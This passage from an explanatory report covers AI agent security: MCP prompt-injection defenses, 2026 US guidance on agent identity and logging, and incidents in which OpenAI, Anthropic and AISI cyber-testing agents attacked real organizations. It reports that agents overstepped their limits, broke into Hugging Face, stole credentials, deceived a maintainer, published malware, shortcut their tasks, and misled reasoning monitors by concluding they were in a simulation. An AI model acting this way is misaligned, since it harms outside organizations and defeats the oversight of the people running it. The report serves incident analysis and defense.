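When Maloyan and Namiot compare their proposed MCP extension with the prompt rule, they credit the extension with the 8.7% attack rate. But they also say that the extension asks for user approval by default, and their table gives 31.7% for that setting. The 8.7% rate comes from the complete ban, which prevented about a third of the tasks that the agents could otherwise complete.

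Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 ordinary tasks and face 10 attacks in a month. At the measured rates, about 3 attacks would succeed under user approval and about 1 under the ban. The ban would prevent roughly two more attacks but leave 2,560 more tasks unfinished. The ban could make sense for an agent with access to medical records, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

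Approval fatigue could also weaken the approval option. It would help to prompt users less often, such as only when private data is about to leave the company. A rule that checks for data moving between servers can't detect this reliably. It wouldn't apply if one server offered both `read_file` and `send_email`, because the stolen payroll would never move from one server to another.

### Official guidance on identity, authorization and logging

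US agencies began to address these problems in 2026, mostly through advice and requests for comment. The most detailed document on identity comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance for the US government and industry. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask questions and set no requirements in the draft, which is dated February.

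Booth and colleagues raise several questions that apply directly to the payroll example, including how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to judge the sensitivity of information it has combined from several sources. They also propose work on recording where prompts and data came from, so that a system can take this into account before it allows an action.

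They also call for logs that nobody can secretly alter and that link each action to both the agent and the person who authorized it. In the payroll case, a log that recorded only the owner's account might make it look as if she sent the file herself. A better log would identify the agent, her original request and the invoice the agent read just before it opened the payroll. This wouldn't prove that the invoice caused the theft, but investigators could examine it first.

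NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk scheduled for 10 November on the project's next steps.

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, announced guidance on adopting agents that companies can use now. It produced the guidance jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA warns that agents can gain more access than intended and that it can be hard to tell who is accountable for their actions.

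Later that month, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) called for careful implementation, clearer protocol specifications and better validation tools to make MCP systems secure by default. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited audit logs among the agency's concerns. A gateway can help with all three if the company also has rules for how agents use their permitted tools.

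NIST's proposed project would initially cover only agents within organizations, where the owner can assign identities and control access. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the project wouldn't at first address attackers who run their own agents.

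## Test environments whose agents reached the real internet

In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing took harmful actions against real organizations. All three were measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The testers had asked for attacks only on test targets, and no outsider had redirected the agents, so these are cases of overreach. They happened even though a developer that tests its own model controls nearly every checkpoint between the model and the network, and so should be well placed to enforce rules in code.

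### OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each run had its own container, an isolated environment with a command line and other tools. Separate controls governed the container's network access.

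Agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public package sites directly, so it ran an internal service that kept copies of packages and could fetch new ones from outside. Some workloads could also read web pages through a filtered service, while others were meant to have no internet access. The agents reached the open internet through a service OpenAI allowed them to use.

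For these evaluations, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the products' usual system prompts or the second agent that reviews risky actions in Codex. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's monitors for models' written reasoning did not run either. Containment therefore depended mostly on the container and its network controls.

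The tasks led agents to search online for the answers instead of finding the weakness themselves. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents already had the right answer but kept going for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

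### What each alarm showed

The agents eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The table shows what defenders at both companies noticed and did.

| Date | What defenders noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flagged scanning inside its research network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
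| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's systems flagged an intrusion | Removed the intruder, closed the weaknesses and began replacing credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
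| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity in its research environment | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face, linked the two incidents and blocked ExploitGym from running |

The 27 June alarm was accurate, and responders traced it to the right source. They also saw that agents in separate runs were communicating. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One likely reason is that the activity looked like part of the test, since a cyber evaluation normally produces scanning and attempted break-ins. Providers have a similar problem distinguishing attackers from security testers.

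On 5 July responders had much stronger evidence, because they could see that someone had taken control of the package service. They removed a credential that many runs had shared, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's developer. These repairs closed one route to the internet, but the agents still had the same difficult tasks and still tended to look for shortcuts. By 8 July, the day after testing resumed, the agents had found another route.

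OpenAI also failed to connect what its staff knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others and noticed unauthorized internet access. The responders of 27 June saw the communication too. Yet OpenAI writes that neither the communication nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

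Hugging Face could end the intrusion in its own systems, but it couldn't stop agents running on someone else's computers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company correctly concluded that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack. It assumed that an attacker was behind them, since nothing in its logs distinguished misuse from overreach.

Safeguards at other companies then slowed Hugging Face's investigation. It wanted to use models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial providers blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its access programme for security professionals.

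The 19 July alarm concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still active. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. When people must investigate an alarm before acting on it, the response can be too slow for agents this fast.

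Neither company could establish the link from its own records. OpenAI had the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of the 19 July alarm, but by then Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the break-in.

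Two staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating part of this history, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a post of the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates, and the investigation focused on how the agents behaved, so the public account of the June alarm and the first repairs comes mainly from OpenAI.

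### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organizations. The earliest was from April.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, which had built the environments, left internet access open, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything to reach it. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and didn't specify which systems Claude could attack. In one evaluation, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website.

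Anthropic did not detect this mistake while the tests ran because it was not monitoring for it. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Claude had used basic methods against them, such as exploiting weak passwords, so better security at the targets might have prevented some of the damage.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that a company was real but assumed the exercise included it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded it was in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model eventually decided its target was real and stopped. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, and described the research model's decision as encouraging.

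Anthropic has since retreated from that view. In a later assessment, it describes rerunning the models from points in the original records, sometimes with the evidence changed. Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions after researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now believes the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing the task.

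Both explanations can be right. As Anthropic still maintains, the incidents would not have happened in sealed environments. But sealing the environments would only have hidden the models' willingness to continue, and somebody might later have given the same models internet access for a legitimate reason.

The later assessment also reports a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records from environments with internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case of similar severity. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

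### AISI's runs with internet access deliberately on

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

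| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't give reliable rates for each model, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents used what it had left online. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

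The sandbox worked as designed, since no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems. But its network filter allowed access to the whole internet, so it couldn't stop an agent from contacting strangers. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

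On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team started reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI's response was much faster than OpenAI's, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and monitoring designed for the evaluation might have caught it sooner.

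Difficult or broken tasks contributed to the incidents at all three organizations. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible, Anthropic's agents sometimes couldn't reach their intended target, and a mistake in some of AISI's prompts made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. These problems don't fully explain the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents overreached even when they had the instructions they needed.

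### Whether production safeguards would have caught the agents

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have flagged its agents' activity. It bases this claim on several tests it ran after the incident, some of which are more convincing than others.

The classifiers would have flagged the high-risk replies in ExploitGym as unsafe. But an honest attempt at an ExploitGym task also involves exploiting software, so this doesn't show that the classifiers can distinguish a permitted attack from one on an outside company. If OpenAI had turned the classifiers on, they would probably have prevented the incident by making the test impossible to run.

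In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the standard harness and system prompt from its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Codex's reviewing agent would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has published a replication.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, although a known incident is easier to recognize than a new one. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and when they received an accurate alert on 27 June, they let the run continue.

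A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. In Anthropic's tests, a new monitor of this kind, run after the model had finished, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checks network connections wouldn't depend on the model's account of where it was. In the same tests, Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of Anthropic's main incidents, and the classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

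### What the developers changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Two sets of network controls enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the group of computers it runs on, so a single flaw shouldn't let an agent out. OpenAI also requires reasoning to be monitored in all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

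OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts more directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when a run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic went further towards automatic intervention. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the tool call before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built the classifier during a pause in its cyber evaluations, after concluding that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

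Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules when they use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model's service, with the access keys kept outside it. Testers should check this before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and specify which systems the model may attack. Anthropic wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access can be false. As Uppala's experiment showed, a model may still ignore an instruction, so Anthropic also asks for live monitoring.

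AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring into its simulated networks. It still wants realistic tests, because a model without internet access may perform worse than an attacker's agent. Finer controls could let an agent download the tools it needs while preventing it from sending messages to strangers. But as with the allowlists around coding agents, a list of permitted sites won't be enough if those sites accept uploads.
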